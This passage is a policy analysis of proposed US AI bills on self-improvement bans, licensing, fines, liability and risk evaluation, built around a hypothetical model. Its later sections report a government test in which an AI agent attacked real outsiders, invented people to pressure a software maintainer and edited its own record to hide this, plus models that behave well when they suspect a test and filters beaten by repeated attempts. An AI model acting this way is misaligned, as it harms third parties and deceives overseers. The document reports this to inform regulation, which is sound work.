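The Reason article reported that in November Casar called for a ban on "recursive self-improvement" and described it as a priority for the next Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Progress could then speed up sharply and might escape human control. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act lists recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

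This would be a better target for a criminal law than intelligence in general, because it is something a company does. Northmoor could keep selling Tamarack to hospitals and programmers, but it could not let Tamarack build the next model on its own.

Lawmakers would still need to decide how much AI help to allow, since AI already speeds up the work of the leading developers. Suppose Tamarack proposes 40 experiments, and an engineer chooses six and studies the results. Most people would call that assistance. If Tamarack chooses the experiments, runs them and trains a successor while the engineers just read a report, the ban should clearly apply. The hard case is an engineer who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without understanding what the model proposes. The SAFE draft's phrase "meaningful human oversight" is meant to address this case, but CAISI would have to turn it into a rule that an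 inspector could check.

A ban would be hard to enforce from outside because the forbidden work happens on the company's own computers. Without evaluators on site, officials would mostly depend on whistleblowers. Casar's proposal would therefore work best if Congress combined it with something like SAFE's testers.

A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Monitoring would give Congress some evidence about where to set limits, but it would not stop a company from automating its research.

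### The objections to licensing

Delay is the most common complaint. Under a strict licence, a shortage of reviewers leaves the public protected but keeps developers waiting.

The queue could grow quickly. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and each review takes 60 days. An agency with two teams, each reviewing one model at a time, could finish about 12 of the 20, so the backlog would grow by about eight models a year. Some of the delayed models would be useful to people who defend hospitals against hackers. Others would be minor updates, so a sensible law would require a full review only when a model had gained important new abilities.

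On paper, SAFE deals with delay fairly well, because evaluators who already work inside a company can start before the model is finished. MONITOR's use of IVOs would let the number of reviewers grow without a new budget from Congress each time. The superintelligence bill has no similar way to reduce delay. Its pause would last until the new department had written its rules, and the sponsors' summary sets no end date. If Congress created the department but didn't fund it, the pause could become permanent.

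The danger of political misuse is harder to deal with. A president could delay a model from a company that had criticised the White House, or approve a dangerous one from a company that had supported it. All three bills would give much of the power to officials who answer to the president. The Commerce Secretary is a member of the cabinet, and the head of Sanders's new department would be too.

Written standards would be the best protection in SAFE. If the Secretary refused to allow Tamarack, Northmoor could ask which standard the model had failed and compare the answer with the evaluators' results. The sponsors also promise due process, which here should include a prompt hearing before someone outside the department. Under MONITOR, an IVO's report could give a company evidence from outside the government. The report would help most if the regulator had to explain in writing why it disagreed.

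A total ban leaves less room for favouritism, since nobody can get permission to build superintelligence. But the vague definition would still allow much of it, because if several companies had models that arguably matched human performance, officials could choose which one to prosecute. The bill's board of expert advisers could object, but its role is only to give technical advice.

Neither SAFE nor MONITOR would override stronger state laws, which gives some protection if the federal government approves too much. In November, California published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. If the state adopted them, it could still act on a model that the federal government had approved. These powers would not help a company whose model the federal government had blocked for political reasons.

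Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, as Marcus warned in 2023. Testing by government staff could spare Northmoor an auditor's bill, unless Congress made developers pay for the service. SAFE's growth limits could also preserve a larger rival's lead. If a rival had trained a model with ten times Tamarack's computation and both companies could only triple theirs each year, Northmoor would still be using less computation after two years than the rival had at the start. CAISI could avoid this by applying the limits only to the most capable models and letting others catch up.

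The pause in the superintelligence bill could hurt challengers even more. It would stop new development but apparently allow companies to go on selling models that the ban did not cover. The current leaders would lose their next product but keep their customers, while a start-up halfway through its first training run would have nothing to sell.

### Prospects in the next Congress

SAFE and MONITOR appeared about a month before the end of this Congress, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce them in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes, and far more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.

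Republicans may find an emergency power easier to accept than a licence. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Beyer said in November that the SAFE sponsors were still taking expert advice on the text and working with the relevant committees.

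## Fines and damages: who would pay, and how much

A company that thinks only about money will break a safety rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. The expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

Suppose Northmoor's safety framework requires three more months of work on Tamarack's safeguards. Releasing the model now would earn an extra $60 million in profit, and the company's lawyers estimate a one-in-four chance that the state will find out and win its case. A $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, has an expected cost of $250,000. The fine would have to be $240 million to cancel out the gain.

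A $1 million fine would be very small for the largest developers. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. That is about $75,000 a minute, so the fine would equal roughly 13 minutes of revenue.

Better detection also lowers the fine needed. If an outside audit raised Northmoor's chance of paying from one in four to three in four, $80 million would be enough.

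The calculation leaves out some costs. A scandal can drive away customers, and a court order can stop the sales that made the violation worthwhile. A small fine may also be enough when a rule is cheap to follow, since few companies would risk $1 million to avoid publishing a plan they have already written. Holding back a finished product costs far more, so a release ban needs much larger fines to deter violations than a disclosure law does.

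### Four ways to set a fine

US bills have used flat fines, daily fines and fines based on training costs. The European Union's AI Act instead allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models.

The table compares the maximum fines for Northmoor and a hypothetical larger rival. The rival earns $40 billion a year and used $1 billion of computing power to train its model.

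| Basis of the fine | Example | Northmoor's maximum | The rival's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | SB 53, one violation | $1 million (0.1% of revenue) | $1 million (0.0025%) |
| Daily sum | FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million (3.8%) | $30 million (0.08%) |
| Training cost | SB 1047, first violation | About $10 million (1.3%) | $100 million (0.25%) |
| Worldwide turnover | EU AI Act | $24 million (3%) | $1.2 billion (3%) |

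Daily fines work well when the company can end the violation, for example by switching off a model. They work less well against a company that publishes dangerous weights, because its lawyers can argue that the violation lasted only one day.

Of these, only a fine based on a share of turnover would burden both companies equally. But a company with a large advertising business would pay more than a specialist AI developer for the same offence, and a start-up with no sales could be fined at most €15 million.

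Even the European fine would not deter Northmoor in this example, because $24 million is less than the $60 million it would gain. Lawmakers could fix this by letting courts take away the profit from an unlawful release and add a penalty.

### Damages grow with the harm

Lawmakers set a fine's maximum in advance, but damages rise with the harm. If Tamarack caused $5 billion in losses, Northmoor could owe $5 billion. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this liability as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release.

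The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the White House's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It did not specify the consequences of failing to do so (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

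Existing law may be too weak to hold anyone liable for harm caused by AI agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person and "no one could be liable under current law". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants Congress or the states to change the law so that liability can rein in these agents.

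Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more hopeful at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that state tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support claims. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Courts have not settled how to divide damages between the company that built a model and the person who gave it instructions, so a hospital harmed by the model might have to spend years in court before learning which of them it should have sued.

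### When the company cannot pay

Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose that releasing Tamarack three months early adds a 2% chance of an attack that does $5 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a company that had to pay in full would wait and give up the $60 million it would gain by releasing early.

But if Northmoor's assets are worth only $2 billion, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is then 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, and the early release is profitable after all. If the attack happened, the victims would not be compensated for the other $3 billion.

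Damages for deaths would quickly use up a company's assets. If courts awarded $10 million per death, Northmoor would be bankrupt after 200 deaths. An attack that killed 10,000 people would cost $100 billion, two and a half times what OpenAI earns in a year at its recent rate.

Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. If criminals used Tamarack through Northmoor's servers, the company's records might show it, but a downloaded copy may leave no record. Northmoor could argue that the attackers learned their method from a textbook or a rival's model. After a biological attack, investigators might never identify the attackers.

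Courts could not work normally after a pandemic that killed most of the population, and there might be nobody left to sue. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds almost nothing to a company's reasons for avoiding a disaster on that scale, although its staff have their own reasons to avoid it.

### Insurance and other ways to cover large losses

The usual remedy is to make developers buy insurance before they release a model. An insurer that covered the full $5 billion would charge at least $100 million for the extra risk of releasing Tamarack early, which would restore Northmoor's reason to wait. The insurer would also want to see the hospital tests before setting a price, and it might offer a discount for better safeguards.

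Insurers have very little experience of AI disasters to base a price on. One flaw could also cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, a kind of risk insurers dislike. If no insurer would sell enough cover for a model, compulsory insurance would in effect let insurers ban its release. That might be sensible for an extremely dangerous model, but lawmakers should make that choice deliberately.

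Nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, US reactor owners must buy private insurance, and they all contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible owner's policy covers. The law also caps the industry's total liability and leaves Congress to decide what to do about damage above the cap. A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members to share the cost.

Another remedy, which Weil suggested in a 2024 paper, is to increase the damages in smaller cases. If Tamarack caused a $10 million outage that could easily have become a $5 billion disaster, a court could add punitive damages for the risk Northmoor had taken. The company could afford to pay them, and would do so before any disaster severe enough to shut down the courts. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the experts on each side would probably disagree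 widely.

### Strict liability or negligence

Negligence law makes only careless developers pay, so it gives Northmoor a clear reward for good safety work. It also seems fair when a criminal misuses a product that its maker tried hard to protect.

But reasonable care may still leave a serious risk. If a 1% chance of disaster remained after Northmoor had done everything a court could ask, the victims would bear that risk under a negligence rule. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions whether negligence is adequate in such cases. Negligence cases also tend to focus more on how carefully a company acted than on whether it should have acted at all. Strict liability makes Northmoor take the remaining 1% into account when it decides whether to release the model.

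Victims would also find a strict liability claim easier to prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design and safety choices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which the law already treats as dangerous even when done carefully.

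The best objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all of a model's harm but collect only part of its benefits. If Tamarack helped hospitals fix thousands of security flaws, most of the savings would go to the hospitals and their patients. Northmoor might therefore withhold a model that does more good than harm. Users might also take less care if the developer always paid.

These objections are strongest for everyday harms, where users control much of what happens and courts can judge their conduct. For catastrophes, strict liability seems the better rule, because victims can do little to protect themselves and the developer has most of the evidence.

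### The competing proposals

The proposals differ mainly in which harms they cover and what victims would have to prove.

| Proposal | Harm covered | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm from almost any AI system | If it was careless or broke a warranty, or if its product was defective |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Catastrophes | Only if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or did not meet the conditions for protection |
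| Future of Life Institute model bill, July 2026 | Catastrophes | Whenever its model caused the harm |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, October 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | If it designed the agent recklessly |
| CLAIM Act draft, October 2026 | Harm by AI agents | Even if it took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Unintended actions by models | For some of the harm to third parties |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that state legislators can copy. It would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could add up over 12 months, so the act could still apply if a developer's AI model caused deaths in separate incidents.

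Northmoor could not defend itself by saying that Tamarack had acted on its own. It would share liability with any other frontier developer whose work had contributed to the model, and victims could collect the full amount from any one of them, which would help if another was bankrupt. Ordinary users and companies that build products on the model would owe nothing under the act, and Northmoor could not use a contract to shift its liability to them.

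If Northmoor published Tamarack's weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Copies could still be used after that, although attackers would probably have better models by then. LawAI has suggested that Congress consider a similar rule covering malicious use of both published and stolen weights.

The ARCH Act's strict rule has a sharp cutoff at 100 deaths. If Tamarack killed 99 people and did none of the other listed damage, their families would have to rely on ordinary law. After one more death, all 100 families could presumably use the strict rule. The bill lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, which is unclear because the 100 deaths are a total, not one person's loss. A court would probably let each family claim for its own loss, but the text should make this explicit. The bill also does not require insurance, so victims of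 the largest disasters might still go unpaid under the strict rule.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). People could sue over careless design, poor warnings or a broken warranty. They could also sue over a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

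That last claim is strict liability, but the victim would still have to prove a defect. Tamarack's hacking ability might not count as one, because the same ability helps hospitals find flaws in their own software. The bill would make a defect somewhat easier to prove by treating a product as defective if it broke a safety law meant to reduce that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes similar product rules for the states.

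Unusually, the AI LEAD Act would let a court make the company that used or supplied Tamarack pay if Northmoor could not. Victims would have a better chance of compensation, but a small clinic could owe money for a flaw it had no way to find. The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It is written to cover harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general and omits companies. Read literally, it would not let a hospital company sue Northmoor.

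In October 2026 Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a less strict rule for hacking. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and the bill would make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness because it usually means someone knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Northmoor's hospital tests would be good evidence of that, but the rule could also encourage a less honest company to run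 fewer tests.

The SAFE draft's rule for unintended actions would fit a case where a clinic asked Tamarack to clear a backlog of appointments and the model broke into an insurer's computers to do it. The rule fits less well if a gang ordered the break-in, because the gang intended it, so victims of deliberate misuse might need another law.

EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing more liability bills for the Congress that begins in January.

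### Illinois's proposed shield for developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would instead protect a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. The protection would apply only to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights.

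A developer could therefore owe damages for carelessly causing 99 deaths but nothing for carelessly causing 100. This reverses the usual effect of liability, because the company would lose its financial reason to be careful once the harm became catastrophic.

As under SB 53, Northmoor could set weak limits in its plan, and it would keep its protection even if it stopped following them the day after release. It could also qualify for protection by writing a similar plan and agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. It would not have to act on the results.

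The shield is also limited to harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. If a gang directed Tamarack's attack on a hospital, the shield would not protect Northmoor.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. PPC Land described the bill as still in committee that month. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, an audit law that took a different approach.

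There is a reasonable argument for giving developers some protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that immunity can in principle encourage companies to be open, because they no longer fear that their disclosures will be used to sue them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposes a smaller exchange of this kind. Developers would disclose technical details of their models, while doctors and lawyers would stay responsible for the advice they give, PYMNTS reports. That makes some sense because a doctor can check an AI system's answer before using it, but the victims of a biological attack would have no such chance.

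A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would protect developers more broadly by not holding them responsible when third parties misuse their tools. This is hard to reconcile with relying on liability to keep AI safe. If criminals used Tamarack to attack a hospital, the hospital would lose the claim it most needs, the one against the developer.

### Whether lawsuits could replace a release ban

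Supporters of liability argue that it makes companies careful without requiring officials to predict which models are dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises in a summary of the AI LEAD Act that the bill does not prescribe the steps a developer must take. Northmoor would choose its own precautions, as under the state disclosure laws, and no agency could delay Tamarack because of a backlog or for political reasons.

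This is a good argument for harms that Northmoor can pay for. If Tamarack shut down one clinic's billing system for a day, compensation could put the clinic back roughly where it was, and a few such payments would encourage Northmoor to fix the problem. A licensing office would be an expensive way to prevent that kind of loss.

The argument fails for mass death. Money can support the families but cannot bring anyone back, and companies are least able to pay for the largest disasters. A release ban or an official review has to work before an attack to prevent it. Even the ARCH Act, the strictest liability proposal here, expressly leaves regulators' powers in place.

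If Congress adopted both, it would have to decide whether official approval should protect a developer from lawsuits. Companies would want it to. But if it did, a careless reviewer could approve Tamarack and leave its victims with no claim against Northmoor. The AI LEAD Act has a better rule, which lets a court consider that a product met the safety rules but still find it defective.

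## How a regulator could judge that a model is dangerous

To decide whether Tamarack is too dangerous to release, an official would need evidence of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and a legal standard for judging that evidence. Every kind of evidence is incomplete, and one of the proposed standards requires more precise numbers than any current test can provide.

### Compute thresholds

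The number of calculations used to train a model is a rough guide to its general capability, but it does not show whether a model such as Tamarack can attack hospitals. A compute threshold therefore works best as a way to choose which models to test.

The threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding better training methods and data that let them reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If the number needed halved every year, a developer could match Tamarack's hacking ability with 1.5 × 10^26 calculations after one year, and with fewer than the threshold of 10^26 after about 19 months. A finished model can also solve harder problems if its operator gives it more computing time for each answer, but the threshold counts only the calculations used in training.

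An early print of the RAISE bill in the New York State Senate would have required developers to test whether a model would become more dangerous if someone modified it, combined it with other software or ran it with more computing power.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would allow officials to raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet it would require them to review the threshold every two years and consider better training methods, which are a reason to lower it.

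### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a task and score the result. The task may be a virology exam or a practical exercise, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital's network. Testers often switch off the model's filters first to find out what it could do for someone who had bypassed them.

Completing a dangerous task in a test proves that a model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. That result also applies only to the version they tested, so FRONTIER treats some later changes, such as publishing the weights or letting customers retrain the model, as possible reasons for a new risk assessment.

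High scores on computer-based tests may not carry over to laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own than with novices, so testing with novices may underestimate what a skilled user could get from the same model.

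### Measuring how much a model helps a novice

To judge the risk from biological weapons, a regulator mainly needs to know how much a model adds to the help people can already find. Romney's 2024 bill would have made officials measure this. The most direct method is a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling steps in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

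Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users got further on most of the intermediate steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could not settle whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the main result ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also uncertain.

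The result is also partly out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. The new analysis found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Bad advice from the models partly caused these errors, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Of the 29 people who had the right materials and method, 12 succeeded, so lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had first seemed.

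*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the evidence that AI models help users with laboratory work as mixed. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

A regulator could ask for a bigger trial, but that takes people and time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared using an unreleased model with using the internet. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable test teams. They decided in advance how much help would count as too much, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But the eight weeks of laboratory work in the 2025 trial would take up most of a 90-day review, not counting the time needed to recruit participants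 and analyse the data.

### Attacks on the safeguards

If Tamarack can attack hospitals, the regulator then needs to know whether Northmoor's safeguards would stop a customer from using it that way. Testers try to get round the filters and record how much effort it takes. They can also check whether the company notices their attempts and closes the account.

A filter's high success rate can be misleading. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Northmoor could greatly reduce that chance by closing the account after the third attempt, so testers need to examine the whole system, not just the filter.

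Testers cannot try every method of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's after the model had undergone weeks of official testing. Testing the safeguards is mostly irrelevant for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filters.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered this during one of its tests in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It switched off the developers' hacking filters and left internet access on to see what a capable attacker might achieve.

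Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

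Nine out of 43 is a worrying rate, but it does not show how often Mythos 5 would do this for an ordinary customer, whose access and task would be different. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in other runs where they had everything they needed. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and offers of help on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Treating the runs as separate trials would therefore make the result seem more certain than it is.

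The incident is also a warning to any government that wants to test models itself. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the institute was not monitoring the exercise itself and noticed them only on 28 July, when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. It then shut everything down within an hour. The institute now plans live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

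### Models that recognise a test

The institute's researchers then looked for the same behaviour in other models by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with no connection to the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and its Opus 5.5 never did.

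An official who saw only those scores might conclude that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but the researchers could not, because the possibility of a test also came up much more often in the newer Anthropic models' runs. It came up in just 2% of Mythos 5's runs. A model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test would get an excellent score, and a law that made release depend on the score would give developers a reason to keep such a model.

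A good score can also mislead if the model stopped only because the attack was difficult. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but when it stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of its task. It might do worse if attacking were easier.

Bad scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake, so it may have attacked because it had correctly inferred that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously. That seems right, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway.

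A regulator also cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. The researchers replayed the July incident and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time they let it continue the task. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

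### A developer's written safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In its safety case, Northmoor might argue that filters stop most attackers, that its staff would catch the rest, and that it could switch Tamarack off if both failed.

This format helps a reviewer find the weakest step. Suppose a gang will definitely try to use Tamarack for a catastrophic attack. Northmoor estimates a 10% chance that the gang gets past the filters and a 10% chance that the staff then miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of disaster is 1%. But a gang skilled enough to beat the filters is probably good at hiding from staff too. If the staff have a 50% chance of missing such a gang, the risk is 5%, so Northmoor could understate the risk by a factor of five even if it reported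 every test result honestly.

The bills discussed here do not use the term, but an early version of New York's bill would have required something similar. Developers would have had to describe their tests in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat them. This is a useful safeguard because the company writing the argument wants to release the model. A reviewer should also ask what evidence would have persuaded the company not to release it.

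### Incidents after release

Evidence from real use avoids many of these problems. Customers try things that testers never thought of, and real use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Under FRONTIER, if new information showed that an earlier favourable assessment of one of the largest companies was no longer valid, that company's IVO would have seven days to report this.

Incidents happen too late to inform a regulator's first decision about a model, and the absence of known incidents may only mean that nobody has noticed them. Small incidents are the most useful to a regulator. If a model breaks into an outside database without hurting anyone, the regulator gets a warning with little harm done, provided that the law makes the company report it.

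### Three legal standards

SB 1047 and New York's original bill would have barred releases that created an "unreasonable risk". Courts have long experience with this kind of standard. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the harm it prevents multiplied by the chance of that harm. By that test, Northmoor should delay Tamarack, because the delay would cost $60 million and prevent $100 million in expected harm. Courts can apply the standard to new dangers without a new law. But a developer may not know whether a court will agree with its judgement of the risk until after it has released the model.

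A fixed capability limit is easier to predict. One example is Altman's proposed test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Congress could also forbid the release of any model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network even once in 20 attempts.

Chance would still affect the result. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time. A developer that could repeat the test and submit its best result would eventually pass, so the law would have to count every attempt. A fixed limit also doesn't account for how good the safeguards are or how much the same ability helps people who defend hospitals.

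FRONTIER uses a third approach for the largest developers. It treats their precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill gives no formula, but the natural one is to multiply the possible loss by its probability.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $500 billion catastrophe.

| Expected benefit | Chance of a $500 billion loss | Expected loss | Result |
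|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | $5 billion | Passes |
| $20 billion | 5% | $25 billion | Fails |
| $30 billion | 5% | $25 billion | Passes |
| $2 billion | 1% | $5 billion | Fails |

With $20 billion in benefits, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4%. The third row shows that a more optimistic sales forecast could make a failing model pass. The last row assumes that a rival already sells a similar product, so the new model adds only $2 billion in benefits. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds.

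Unlike Hand's formula, the rule also has the weakness of not requiring safeguards that are worth their cost. A model with $20 billion in benefits and a 1% risk passes even if a $10 million safeguard would halve that risk. Hand's formula would require the safeguard because it would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm.

Small risks also add up. If companies released 20 such models in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, even though every model had passed the regulator's test. Many people would reject those odds even though the expected benefits were larger than the expected harm, because the benefits might go mainly to customers and investors while anyone could suffer the losses.

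A model that failed this test could still stay on the market. An emergency order requires an "imminent" risk, and a 5% chance of disaster spread over several years might not qualify.

### Whether any test can tell 1% from 5%

No current test can reliably show whether a model is dangerous. The novice trial could not establish whether AI helped or hindered people on its main measure, and measuring that effect is only one step in estimating the risk of an attack. An analyst would also have to estimate how many people want to make a weapon, how many of them would choose the model, whether they could get materials, and whether the police would stop them. Small errors in each of these estimates could easily change the estimated risk from 1% to 5%.

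A regulator also cannot determine from experience whether a model is dangerous. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 4% would require a record of about 74 comparable models that had completed their time on the market without a catastrophe. The industry is too young to have such a record, and each new model is usually more capable than the ones before it.

Tests are much better at detecting large differences. If one model breaks into the hospital network in 18 of 20 attempts and another never does, an official has good reason to treat them differently. Tests can also show that a particular safeguard has failed. A regulator could use FRONTIER's rule to block the clearest cases, but it should ask for a range rather than a single figure. For Tamarack, the range might be 0.5% to 8%, which includes both passing and failing results.

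### Who would judge

CAISI is the obvious candidate within government, and could use classified information about weapons more easily than an IVO. But if five companies each submitted four models a year, its entire $15 million budget would come to $750,000 a model. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, which would come to at least $5 million for each of those 20 models. The UK incident suggests that CAISI would also need to spend some of that money on containing and monitoring its own tests.

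IVOs might be harder for a president to pressure, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judge. FRONTIER would require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent.

A judge is more independent than either, but has little technical training and would have to choose between experts hired by opposing sides. Courts are also slow. They seem better suited to checking whether an official followed the rules and had real evidence than to deciding for themselves whether Tamarack can attack a hospital.

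The developer knows the model best and has the strongest reason to approve it. Outsiders need its help to test the model well. The UK researchers, for example, relied on full access to the models' written reasoning to find out how often the models suspected they were being tested. CAISI could apply the "trust but verify" approach of Singer and colleagues to a release decision by repeating the most important tests and adding some of its own, chosen without telling the developer in advance. The developer should not make the final decision, at least when its own tests have found an ability that could cause a catastrophe.

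### Who has to prove it, and the cost of a mistake

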